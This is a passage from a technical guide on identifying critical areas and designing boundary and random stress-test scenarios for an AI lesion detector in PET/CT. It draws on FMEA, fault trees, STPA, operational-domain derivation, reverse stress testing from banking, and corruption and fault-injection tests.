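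Some teams in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues wrote the scores side by side as a three-digit number with severity first, which sorts failures mainly by severity. Others used a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and likelihood. In *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice*, a working group of the German Society of Medical Physics applied the RPN, a risk matrix and "action priority" to the same breast cancer treatment. Action priority replaces the RPN's multiplication with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of the three scores.

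These methods avoid the faulty arithmetic, but they still depend on the experts' scores. A team that has real failure rates can multiply those instead, as in the example of the two failures.

### Fault trees

FMEA starts with individual failures and works forward to their effects. Fault tree analysis starts with a harmful outcome and works backwards to its causes, which makes it easier to see how failures combine.

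The fault tree by Mercolli and colleagues begins with a patient receiving the wrong treatment. This happens if the physicians prescribe the wrong treatment or the clinic delivers the right one incorrectly. Either error is enough, so an "or" gate joins them. A faulty detector result leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also miss the error, so an "and" gate joins these.

Probabilities behave differently at each kind of gate. For rare events, the probability at an "or" gate is roughly the sum of the probabilities of its causes. At an "and" gate, the team needs the probability of one event given that the other has happened:

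$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses an important lesion in 2% of scans, and that physicians overlook 10% of such lesions when they read scans without it. If the two errors were independent, both would miss a lesion in 0.2% of scans. But the lesions that the detector misses may be faint ones that physicians also find difficult, and a physician who trusts the detector may look less carefully where it has marked nothing. If physicians overlook half of the lesions that the detector misses, both miss a lesion in 1% of scans, five times as many. Conditions that cause both the detector and the physician to err are therefore especially critical.

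This also affects where a clinic should put its safeguards. Mercolli and colleagues point out that the clinic could in principle concentrate them all on the physicians' decision, although they prefer to have several safeguards. Huq and colleagues warn that relying on a single check leaves the patient unprotected when that check fails.

### Hazards without a failed component

FMEA and fault trees mainly identify failures in individual steps. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, can also identify hazards that arise when every component works as designed. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as a result of inadequate control rather than of a chain of component failures.

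The vehicle security expert whom Crabtree and colleagues interviewed gave the example of a car's braking data, which engineers would normally encrypt because it can reveal private information. But if the brakes need that data, anyone who deletes the encryption key can disable the brakes. The danger comes from connecting the encryption to the brakes, even though both work as designed.

An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what makes each decision and what information they receive. For each decision, the team asks when the resulting action would be unsafe, such as when it comes too late, happens in the wrong situation or doesn't happen at all. It then works out why the decision-maker might act that way and writes a requirement to prevent it.

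For the lesion detector, the loss might be a patient who receives the wrong treatment, and the unsafe action might be a physician ruling out further disease too early. The team could then arrive at a scenario in which a hospital lowers its tracer dose to reduce patients' exposure to radiation. The scanner works properly, and at ordinary doses the detector is as accurate as its developer promised. But the new scans are noisier than any the developer had in mind, and the detector misses a faint lesion. The screen shows the same "no lesions found" message as for an ordinary scan, so the physician has no reason to be suspicious.

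*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists three common problems for human operators, all of which appear in this scenario. The physician gets poor feedback from the system, misunderstands how it behaves, and follows a procedure that nobody updated when the dose changed.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how a team derives a requirement by inverting a hazard. In this case, the detector must read the dose from the scan file and warn the physician if it is too low, which is easy to test.

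STPA analyzes the system around the model, so a team can use it even when nobody can explain how the model reaches its results. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes this point about the most advanced AI systems. A variant called STPA-Sec covers deliberate attacks, and *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) considers using it for medical devices that contain machine learning.

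STPA's main drawback is the amount of work it takes. Hindmarsh and colleagues list a 2016 study by Pawlicki and colleagues that applied both STPA and FMEA to the same type of radiotherapy. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. STPA also doesn't score its scenarios, so the team needs another way to decide which ones matter most. Only six of the 62 reviewed analyses used STPA. A small team might apply FMEA to the whole process and use STPA only where people and software rely on each other.

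### Asking experts for estimates

FMEA and fault trees both need numbers that often come from expert opinion. If the experts score a failure together, the first or most senior person to speak can influence the rest. It is better to collect estimates separately, share them without names, discuss the reasons behind them and then let everyone revise their estimates in private.

The discussion is most useful where people disagree. Suppose five experts score how often the detector will miss a tumour near the bladder, and their scores are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9. The 9 might come from a nuclear medicine physician who knows that FDG collects in urine and can hide a tumour there. In a discussion, the physician can explain this to the others, who would not learn it from an average score.

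The team can also ask for frequencies, such as the number of failures in 10,000 scans, and convert them to scores afterwards. This makes inconsistencies easier to spot. In the PET/CT table by Mercolli and colleagues, the three causes of a faulty model prediction have occurrence scores of 1, 3 and 2. On the original scale, these correspond to a combined frequency of about 0.08%. But faulty AI output has a score of 6, which means between 0.2% and 0.5%. The table is only a simplified example, but a real team would have to explain the difference.

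Calibration questions help show how far to trust each expert. The facilitator asks about quantities whose true values are known, such as the share of last year's scans that the hospital had to repeat. Each expert gives a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain only five of ten answers is probably overconfident. Some methods, including one by the mathematician Roger Cooke, give more weight to experts who do well on these questions.

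Radiotherapy teams have mostly used simpler methods. According to Hindmarsh and colleagues, some discussed each failure until they agreed, and others surveyed their members. Only two of the 62 analyses used experts' probability estimates instead of scores or risk categories.

The limited evidence on the accuracy of expert scores is discouraging. *Radiotherapy Risk Estimation Based on Expert Group Survey* (Koo, Shin and colleagues, 2019) compared 19 Korean medical physicists' scores for 144 kinds of incident with 1,163 incidents from an international reporting system. The experts' top ten, ranked by occurrence multiplied by detectability, had no item in common with the top ten ranked by number of reports.

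Koo and colleagues still call FMEA a good predictor in general, partly because detectability scores were "identical" for 79% of the items. That figure appears to include every item except the 30 whose scores differed by more than 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. The scores matched exactly for only 25 items.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the experts. Most of the reports came from Europe, where some Korean problems don't arise. For example, the physicists gave their second-highest score to inconsistent spelling of patients' names, which happens when staff write Korean names in English. Hospitals reported incidents voluntarily and could only report the ones they noticed. The survey also included only physicists, and Koo and colleagues expect a more varied group would have done better. The study doesn't describe any discussion round or calibration questions, so we can't tell whether those would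 have helped.

Scores also vary widely between hospitals. Hindmarsh and colleagues review a 2016 study by Teixeira and colleagues, in which three Brazilian sites assessed the same type of treatment using the same scale and threshold. One site rated 22 of its 135 failure modes as high-risk, and another rated 110 of 146. The sites may have differed in safety, but Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing RPNs across sites. A developer therefore shouldn't copy a hospital's scores into its own analysis, although it can borrow the list of failures.

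### What data add

Incident records can reveal failures that the experts didn't think of. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* describes how a later AAPM task group compared its own list of failures with national and international error databases. Reports of near misses are particularly useful, according to Huq and colleagues, because they also show what stopped the failure from reaching the patient. But a lesion that both the detector and the physician miss may appear in an incident report only years later, or never. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a failure is rare, especially for a new product.

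The team can also find critical areas by looking for errors in subgroups. The research director in the study by Crabtree and colleagues mentioned pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood and turned out to be less accurate on darker skin. The lesion detector's team could compare results by body weight, scanner model, cancer type and lesion size. If the detector fails on three of ten scans in a subgroup, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the team should treat the result as a reason to collect more scans rather than as a measurement of the failure rate.

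Checking subgroups one at a time can miss combinations, such as heavy patients who received a low dose. A second model can search for these. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, tried this with models that predict future values of monthly data. They used 49,794 series of data from three collections and recorded the forecasting error $e_i$ for each series. They then labelled an error as large if it exceeded a threshold $\tau$:

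$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_i > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\tau$ so that about 10% of the errors in their validation data counted as large. They then described each series with 42 statistical features, such as its trend, and trained a second model to predict from these features whether the error would be large. Because large errors were rare, they also created synthetic examples of them for training.

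Inácio and colleagues judged the second model by its AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With the better of two methods for making synthetic examples, the model scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on the three collections. Without synthetic examples, it scored 0.73 on one collection but only 0.52 and 0.57 on the other two. An analysis of the model suggested which features were associated with large errors, and a team could use such information to choose test conditions.

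The predictions got worse as Inácio and colleagues raised the threshold to focus on the largest errors, which are the most important ones for a stress test to find. They also worked only with monthly forecasts, so the method may perform differently on PET/CT scans. A model of this kind learns from past errors, so if the developer's data contain no patients with tumours near the bladder, someone on the team still has to think of them.

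## Turning critical areas into boundary scenarios

"Faint lesions in noisy scans" is a critical area, but a team can't test it until someone decides how noisy the scans should be, which patients they should show and what the detector should do. A boundary scenario specifies all three in enough detail for another team to run the same test.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, a logical scenario gives every parameter a range and a distribution, and a concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value. A team can get from a critical area to a concrete scenario in five steps:

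1. List the parameters that affect the critical area.
2. Find the limits of each parameter.
3. Decide how far beyond those limits to test.
4. Choose which combinations to test.
5. Write down the reason for the scenario and the expected behaviour.

For faint lesions in noisy scans, the parameters include the tracer dose, the delay between injection and scan, the scan duration, the patient's weight, and the size and uptake of the lesion. The process map and fault tree should already contain most of them. The team has to be able to measure each parameter, so it would use the number of counts (photon pairs that the scanner detects from radioactive decays) rather than "poor image quality".

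The team should write the expected behaviour before it runs the test. Otherwise, people can easily talk themselves into accepting whatever the detector does.

### Where the limits come from

A team can take a limit from physics, equipment specifications, recorded data or expert judgement.

| Source | What it is good for | Main weakness | Example for PET/CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Ruling out what can't happen | Often allows far more than hospitals ever do | The tracer's radioactivity halves about every 110 minutes |
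| Equipment specification | Showing what the scanner and software accept | Describes the scanner, not the detector | The heaviest patient the scanner table can carry |
| Recorded data | Showing what has happened, and how often | Contains nothing about conditions nobody recorded | Doses and body weights in a hospital's past scans |
| Expert judgement | Explaining practice and spotting new risks | Experts can be overconfident or share a blind spot | How long a patient should fast before the scan |

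Physics also links parameters to each other. If a scan starts 55 minutes late, half of one half-life has passed and about 71% of the expected radioactivity is left. Fewer decays mean fewer counts, and the relative noise in $N$ counts is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a scan with half the counts has about 41% more noise. The image reconstruction software changes the exact figure, but the team can check its simulated scans against this calculation.

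Disagreement between sources often points to a good test. Suppose the scanner table can carry 200 kg, but the heaviest patient in the training data weighed 130 kg. The developer has no evidence that the detector works above 130 kg, so the operational domain should end there. Hospitals can still scan heavier patients, so the range from 130 to 200 kg is an obvious place to test.

### Deriving operational conditions from data

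If a team gives each parameter its own range, the operational domain is a box, and some corners may contain combinations of conditions that nobody has seen. For example, a hospital that adjusts the dose to body weight may have scanned 150 kg patients and given doses suited to 50 kg patients, but never given a 150 kg patient such a low dose.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gives any new condition $x$ a local score $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The method combines the local scores into one:

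$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \left(1 - \alpha_i(x)\right)$$

If a new condition has local scores of 0.6 and 0.5 from two recorded conditions and zero from the rest, its combined score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The new condition counts as inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the team holds back some of its records and decides what share of similar future conditions it is willing to exclude by mistake. If the team also has records of conditions that don't belong in the domain, the method reduces the influence of nearby points until those conditions score low enough.

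Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. They already knew each part's intended domain, so they could compare it with the one the method derived. With a threshold meant to exclude 10% of similar conditions, over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the intended domain. But it accepted only 59% of the conditions in the intended vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of either.

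The rejected conditions make good candidates for boundary scenarios because the developer has promised to handle them but has no data on them.

The method also handles gaps in the data better than a simple outline does. When Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical data, the tightest convex outline around the remaining points accepted 54.7% of held-out conditions from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of conditions to exclude.

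Christensen and colleagues stress that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. If a hospital's records include many patients who ate before their scan, the method will treat a recent meal as normal. Christensen and colleagues didn't test what happens when conditions change after development. They intend the method to support experts rather than replace them.

### Refining limits through causal risk analysis

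*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts with hazards and brings in data later. It uses the example of a self-parking car that has to detect pedestrians.

The first step is to draw a graph of what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and link each ability to the conditions it depends on. The next is to take a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and trace the events that lead to it and follow from it. A fault tree breaks these events down into measurable conditions, including rain, fog, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. The starting limits come from an industry guide, in which heavy rain begins at 0.77 cm an hour and the densest class of fog cuts visibility to under 60 metres.

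Finally, they refine the limits with decision trees, which learn if-then rules from simulated drives. A rule can combine several conditions, so the limit on speed can depend on the rain.

The published rules show why experts need to check the result. Under certain light, fog and sun conditions, one rule puts a car travelling faster than 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts a car travelling faster than 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is no heavier than 1.84 cm an hour. Under these rules, a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is therefore both inside and outside the domain. Perhaps the first rule should apply only to speeds between the two values, but then driving faster would bring the car back into its safe domain, which is hard to explain physically.

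The study is a proof of concept and reports no accuracy figures for the refined limits. Its most useful idea for other teams is to do the hazard analysis before learning the limits, so that experts have a causal explanation to compare each learned limit with.

### How far beyond a limit to test

Three test values per limit are usually a good start: one just inside it, one just outside it, and the most extreme value the team considers possible. The value just outside has to differ from the limit by more than the measurement error. If a hospital measures doses to within 5%, a test at 2% below the minimum dose isn't meaningfully different from a test at the minimum.

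Suppose the detector's domain requires at least 80% of the standard dose. The team might test at 85%, 75% and 50%. At 85%, the detector should find the lesion. At 75%, it should warn the physician that the dose is too low, even if it also finds the lesion. The test at 50% shows how bad the outcome could be if the warning failed or the physician ignored it.

If the detector works at 75% and fails at 50%, the team can keep testing the midpoint to find where it starts to fail. Four more rounds would narrow the range to less than two percentage points, provided performance falls steadily as the dose is reduced.

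### Making "unlikely but possible" testable

Banks face a similar question about how extreme a test should be. In 2009, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, issued principles to fix weaknesses exposed by the financial crisis. It later replaced them with its *Stress testing principles* (2018). Its current chapter, *Stress testing* (2026), calls for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible".

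The chapter sets conditions that help in judging whether a scenario is "plausible", though it doesn't define the word. The variables in a scenario must be consistent with each other, and a written narrative must explain how the scenario captures the risk. A bank that leaves out an important risk should document why. The committee also accepts scenarios with no historical precedent when new vulnerabilities appear or when the historical data contain no severe crisis.

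For an AI system, a team can turn "unlikely but possible" into a rule by requiring at least one of three kinds of support.

A boundary scenario can draw on a condition already documented in practice, such as an arms-down scan of a patient with a liver lesion. *Maintaining SUV Accuracy in Low-Count PET with PETfectior* (2025) compared 258 ordinary FDG studies with half-count versions that AI software had denoised. The processed versions preserved every lesion except one, in the liver of a woman with colon cancer. She had been scanned with her arms at her sides, which can cause artefacts in the abdomen, but a single case can't show that her arm position caused the miss.

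Experts accept a causal path to the boundary condition when they can describe each step from an ordinary situation and nobody on the team can name a step that couldn't happen. This criterion covers new risks, such as a hospital adopting a lower dose next year, and deliberate attacks, for which past frequency is a poor guide.

Before looking at individual scenarios, the team sets an explicit minimum for a condition's estimated frequency. At 20,000 scans a year, for example, a minimum of 1 in 1,000 would include any condition that affects at least 20 scans (both figures are illustrative). The team might set a lower minimum for conditions that could lead to a patient's death.

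If a condition doesn't appear in $n$ independent scans, its true frequency could still be as high as about $3/n$, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The team would need about 3,000 scans without a single case to conclude, at that confidence level, that a condition occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scans.

### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, testers start with a bad outcome and look for what could cause it, rather than starting with a scenario and observing what happens, as in an ordinary stress test.

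*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which 110 banks each had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would reduce their core capital ratio, a measure of their ability to absorb losses, by at least three percentage points. ECB staff based this target on past crises, in which the ratio typically fell by about 2.25 to 2.5 points. Each bank had to choose the scenario most relevant to its own business rather than the most likely one. The scenarios varied widely, and about a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East.

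For the lesion detector, the outcome might be that a physician sees "no lesions found" and sends a patient for surgery, although the cancer has already spread to the liver. Working backwards, the team asks what could make a liver lesion disappear from the detector's output. Noise could hide it, the patient's breathing could blur it, or a scaling error could make it too faint. The team then asks why the physician wouldn't notice, and keeps tracing causes until it reaches conditions it can create in a test.

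A team can also do this with numbers, for example by lowering the simulated dose until the detector misses 20% of the lesions it found at the full dose. If this happens at 60% of the standard dose, the team has found a realistic danger. If it only happens at 5%, which no hospital would use, the detector may cope well with low doses, or the simulation may add too little noise. ECB Banking Supervision draws the same distinction when a bank reaches the target only in a statistically implausible crisis. Either the bank carries little risk, or its models don't respond enough to the scenario.

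The ECB exercise also showed that many banks planned similar emergency measures, which may work less well if all the banks act at once. A safeguard for the lesion detector could have the same problem if it sends low-dose scans to a second physician. That works for one patient, but during a tracer shortage every patient might get a low dose on the same day, and the hospital might not have enough physicians.

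### Choosing combinations

Ten factors with three levels each produce $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, and each combination needs several scans.

A pairwise covering array is a much shorter list of tests, in which every combination of values for any two factors appears at least once. With three factors at two levels, four tests can replace eight:

| Test | Dose | Arms | Body weight |
|---|---|---|---|
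| 1 | Ordinary | Up | Ordinary |
| 2 | Ordinary | Down | High |
| 3 | Low | Up | High |
| 4 | Low | Down | Ordinary |

The savings grow quickly with more factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of values, so the list must cover 405 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair. The list needs at least nine tests, because any two factors have nine combinations and each test covers only one of them. Mathematicians have found lists of about 15 tests.

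The table also shows what pairwise testing can miss. None of its four tests combines a low dose, arms down and a high body weight, which could well be the hardest case for the detector. With ten factors at three levels each, there are 3,240 combinations of three values. Fifteen tests can cover at most 1,800 of them, so at least 44% never appear. A three-way array would cover them all but would need at least 27 tests, and usually more. A sensible compromise is to use a pairwise array for broad coverage and add the dangerous larger combinations by hand.

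A covering array doesn't weigh combinations by likelihood or harm, and it can include impossible ones. The team should tell the software which pairs to avoid before it generates the list, because deleting an impossible test afterwards also removes any valid pairs that appeared only in that test.

To estimate how often two conditions occur together, the team needs to know whether they are related. Suppose each has a probability of 0.01. If they are independent, both occur in $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ of scans, or two of 20,000 scans a year. If the second occurs in half of the scans where the first does, both occur in $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$ of scans, or 100 a year. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, a team that wrongly assumed independence would leave the combination out.

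Such links are common in hospitals. A patient in severe pain may be unable to raise their arms and may also ask to stop the scan early, which reduces the number of counts. Experts can often name a shared cause like this, even when the records are too sparse to measure how strong the link is.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

Road-vehicle engineers use ISO 21448, their standard for hazards without a failed component, to sort scenarios. As Hodge and colleagues explain, it divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are safe, which gives four areas:

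| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Under the standard, developers should identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. Verification covers the known hazardous scenarios in area 2, and validation is used to find the unknown ones in area 3. A newly discovered hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. It reaches area 1 only after the team has fixed the problem or reduced the risk enough.

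Most scenarios from expert analysis belong in area 2, because someone had to think of the hazard first. A team that tests only these scenarios learns little about area 3, so it also needs a way to find cases that its experts didn't imagine. It can, for example, sample randomly from a model of the domain or use software that searches for difficult cases.

### Edge cases proposed by language models

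Hodge and colleagues published such a system in October 2026. It uses two language models small enough to run on a laptop. One writes scenarios from a description of the environment, the system under test and its requirements. The other criticises each draft, and the first revises it. Hodge and colleagues chose two different models because a single model tended to approve its own work.

In the test, a simulated robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. Each scenario specified the positions of up to 20 tiles and 10 obstacles, and the robot attempted it 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 or fewer attempts, hit obstacles more than 24 times, or reached less than 75% of the tiles on average, the testing system created similar scenarios. Otherwise, it looked for a different scenario.

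Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these language-model scenarios with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about 80% of its runs in the random scenarios. It completed a smaller share in the language-model scenarios and had more collisions. The worst scenario surrounded the robot's starting point with densely packed obstacles. Over 50 attempts, the robot ran out of time 15 times, went to the wrong tile seven times and had 89 collisions. A similar scenario caused many collisions too, so the team could identify crowding near the start as a triggering condition.

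However, the language models usually chose the maximum number of tiles and obstacles, while the random generators varied both, so some of the difference may come from having more objects in the room rather than from a clever layout. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have made the comparison fairer.

Other results were mixed too. The language models covered less of the room than random placement did, and one random generator also found a very difficult scenario by chance. In the language models' scenarios, the robot failed more often, but its typical final reward was higher. Hodge and colleagues suspect that the system sometimes made a hard scenario easy when trying to create a similar one. They recommend using random generation for coverage and language models for additional hard cases.

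The models also generated some scenarios with more than 10 obstacles, despite clear instructions not to. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the system from the prompt in a separate check, the model placed obstacles on the robot's starting point. They recommend ordinary software checks to catch such errors.

Language models could propose scenarios for the lesion detector in much the same way, but checking them would be harder. A program can count obstacles, but a nuclear medicine physician may have to judge whether an unusual pattern of tracer uptake could occur. Hodge and colleagues have tested their system only on this one simulated task.

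### Three scenarios for the lesion detector

The scenarios below come from critical areas found in the earlier analysis. Each counts as possible for a different main reason. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Arms down, few counts | Tumour beside a full bladder | Mistyped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical area | Faint liver lesions in noisy scans | Tumours hidden by tracer in urine | Errors in scaling the PET values |
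| Boundary conditions | Arms at the sides, and half the ordinary number of counts | Full bladder, with a tumour less than 10 mm from its wall | Staff enter 57 kg instead of 75 kg before they calculate the dose |
| Why it is possible | Precedent: a published arms-down scan in which processing hid a liver lesion. Pain could also shorten the scan | Causal path: the kidneys pass FDG into the urine, and some patients can't empty their bladder | Frequency: an audit found eight weight errors of this size in 2,000 scans |
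| Reason for choosing it | The detector and the physician may both miss the lesion | Ordinary test sets contain few such tumours | One mistake affects both the dose and the scaling |
| Expected behaviour | Mark the lesion and warn about the low count | Mark the tumour separately, or report that the area is unreadable | Warn that the weight differs from earlier records, and mark every lesion it marks with the correct weight |
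| Unacceptable behaviour | "No lesions found" without a warning | Treating the tumour as part of the bladder without comment | Missing a lesion without a warning |

Writing the arms-down scenario reveals a gap in the detector's operational domain, which covers age, dose and scanner model but not arm position. The developer has to decide whether to include arms-down scans and, if not, give the detector a way to recognise them. The published study created its low counts artificially, so it is a precedent only for the arms-down position. The scenario's low count relies on the causal explanation about pain.

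The bladder scenario is inside the domain, but a physician may be unable to separate the tumour from the urine on the PET image, so the expected behaviour allows the detector to report that the area is unreadable. If the CT image shows the tumour clearly, the team could require the detector to mark it.

The mistyped weight lowers every scaled PET value. If the hospital also calculates the dose from that weight, the patient receives 24% less tracer, which raises the relative noise by about 15%. A test that changed only the weight in the scan file would miss the added noise and be too mild, unless the mistake was made after the injection.

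### Recognising scenarios that are too mild or impossible

The simplest sign of a mild scenario is that its conditions are common. ECB Banking Supervision compared the banks' economic shocks with the historical distribution of each variable, and a hospital can do the same with its scans. If a quarter of last year's patients received a dose as low as the one in the scenario, the dose isn't a boundary condition.

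A scenario can also seem severe but barely change the image. Halving the counts should raise the noise in a uniform part of the liver by roughly 40%. If it rises by only 5%, a noise filter may be hiding the change, or the simulation may be wrong. The team can also run the scenario on an early version of the detector that is known to be weak in the area being tested. If even this version passes easily, the scenario probably doesn't separate good detectors from bad ones.

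Impossible scenarios often contain values that contradict each other. If a scan starts an hour late, the tracer has partly decayed, so the simulated image should have more noise. It should also show higher uptake in many tumours, because they continue to take up FDG during the extra hour. A mistyped weight that makes a lesion fainter does the same to the rest of the image, so a test image in which only the lesion fades doesn't represent that mistake.

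Some unrealistic images are hard to spot from the numbers alone, so the team can show physicians pairs of scans, one real and one altered, and ask them to pick the altered one. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 pairs right. If physicians do that well, the alteration has left visible traces, and the detector may be reacting to those traces instead of the condition the team wanted to test.

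The expected behaviour can be impossible even when the scan is realistic. If no expert can find the lesion on the altered scan, it may be unfair to expect the detector to mark it, and it would be better to require a warning.

A team shouldn't reject a scenario only because it has never happened. It should record its reason for each rejection and review the rejected scenarios regularly, since a dose that no hospital uses today could become routine with the next generation of scanners.

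## Designing random interventions

With random interventions, the team chooses ranges and a probability distribution, and software draws the test cases. Some draws will combine conditions that nobody would have combined by hand, such as a slightly late scan, a small shift between the PET and CT images, and a lesion just under the diaphragm. If the distribution resembles conditions in hospitals, the team can also estimate how often the detector fails, with a confidence bound.

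Random draws never leave the ranges the team set, so a team that forgot to include arm position won't discover the omission this way. They also tend to miss the worst cases, which usually take a deliberate search to find.

### Noise and image corruption

Many corruption tests follow ImageNet-C, a set of photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, with each kind of corruption at five levels of severity. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) reports that medical imaging adopted the idea more slowly. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) describes a medical counterpart, MediMeta-C, which applies seven corruptions to chest X-rays, retinal images and other pictures, also at five levels.

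Random noise added to medical images should match the scanner. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) pairs types of medical image with their typical noise, such as speckle for ultrasound and, for CT, Poisson noise, which comes from counting individual photons. It doesn't cover PET, so a PET/CT team has to choose the PET noise itself.

The easiest choice is Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. In *LoRe-MIM*, Bhattacharya, Wagle and colleagues (2026) tested a PET/CT model by adding this noise to every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). They set its standard deviation to a tenth of the normal variation in the training images, separately for PET and CT.

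Removing counts is more realistic. A PET scanner can store a list of the events it detects, and *Validation of a Deep-Learning Coregistration Framework for Long–Axial-Field-of-View PET/CT Using Low-Radiation-Exposure Protocols* describes deleting events at random until 50%, 25% or 12.5% remained. By the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule, this raises the relative noise in the counts by about 41%, 100% and 183%. The reduced images line up exactly with the original, so testers can keep the experts' lesion markings, much as *Impact of dose reduction and multi‐parametric harmonization on multi‐organ radiomics robustness* uses one set of organ outlines for every dose level. However, the team needs the raw data, which hospitals don't always keep.

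Severity levels are easier to interpret if they relate to what physicians can do. In *Lung lesion detectability on images obtained from decimated and CNN-based denoised [18F]-FDG*, readers' judgements of whether lung lesions were malignant did not deteriorate on images without denoising until simulated tracer activity fell below 30% of the ordinary level. A team might therefore test at 75%, 50% and 30% of the ordinary counts, where a physician could still be expected to see most lesions.

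Many published levels have no such anchor. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026), for example, describes its five levels as controlled changes rather than calibrated clinical grades. The team should also report each level separately, because the best model at one level may not be the best at another, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows for changes in contrast.

### Random scenario parameters

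Software can draw as many concrete scenarios from a logical scenario's ranges as the team can run. Bhattacharya and colleagues, for example, simulated patients moving between the CT and PET scans by rotating each CT image by a random angle between −5° and 5° and shifting it by up to two voxels sideways and front to back. They left the PET image in place.

They drew these values uniformly, which makes a rotation of 4° to 5° as likely as one of 0° to 1°. Small movements are probably more common in hospitals, so the average result wouldn't estimate a clinical failure rate. They also never shifted the image along the length of the body, which is the main direction in which breathing moves the liver. A team worried about liver lesions would need to add shifts in that direction, preferably with distances measured on its own scans.

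### Random faults

In fault injection, testers deliberately disturb a component or signal while the system runs. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) lists eight sensor faults for cars, including a wrong gain, slow drift, lost data packets and a sensor stuck at one value. Several have counterparts in PET/CT. A mistyped body weight acts like a wrong gain, and slices that go missing during transfer resemble lost packets.

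*FaultGene* (2026) covers faults in timing and hardware. Its test system for self-driving software delays sensor data by a controlled amount and treats data that arrive too late for the model to use as lost. It also flips individual bits in the processor and lets the error spread through later calculations. Short delays hardly affect a lesion detector that works on finished scans, but a flipped bit or a missing slice could.

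Testers have to decide where in the software to introduce a fault. Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated a missing PET or CT image by setting all its values to zero. Their preprocessing rescales each image so that its average is zero, so a zero inserted after that step would represent average intensity rather than a missing image. A real transfer might also fail differently, for example by leaving the file incomplete or attaching another patient's CT. It is safer to create the fault where it would occur in the hospital and let the software process it from there.

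The same applies to missing fields. If the body weight is blank, the detector should not scale the PET values. In a hypothetical case, such a test might show that a library fills in a default of 70 kg without a warning.

Hospitals rarely know how often these faults happen, so fault tests are better for checking how the system reacts than for estimating its overall failure rate.

### Random rewording of text

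The lesion detector reads only images, but suppose its developer adds a feature that extracts the cancer type from the referral letter. The team would then need to vary the letter's text without changing its meaning. *perturber* (2026) offers a catalogue of such changes, including typos, extra spaces and capital letters, along with an unchanged copy for comparison.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) specifies precisely how to generate typos. The number of typos follows a binomial distribution, as if each eligible piece of text had the same independent chance of getting one. Software then replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key or doubles it. For ordinary questions, it changes only the problem and leaves the instructions to the model intact.

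A language model can make larger changes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used Llama-3-8B to swap or remove the patient's gender in clinical texts, with instructions to change nothing else. The model's random seed was fixed, as was its temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. Someone still has to check the results, because the model might also change the medical facts, for example by turning "no sign of spread" into "sign of spread".

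Comparing models with clinicians can help show whether a change made the case harder for everyone. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), clinicians answered the same kinds of triage question as the language models. On one task with gender removed, the clinicians were right 80.6% of the time and the older model GPT-4o 81.8%, and their confidence intervals overlapped widely.

### Fixing and recording the draws

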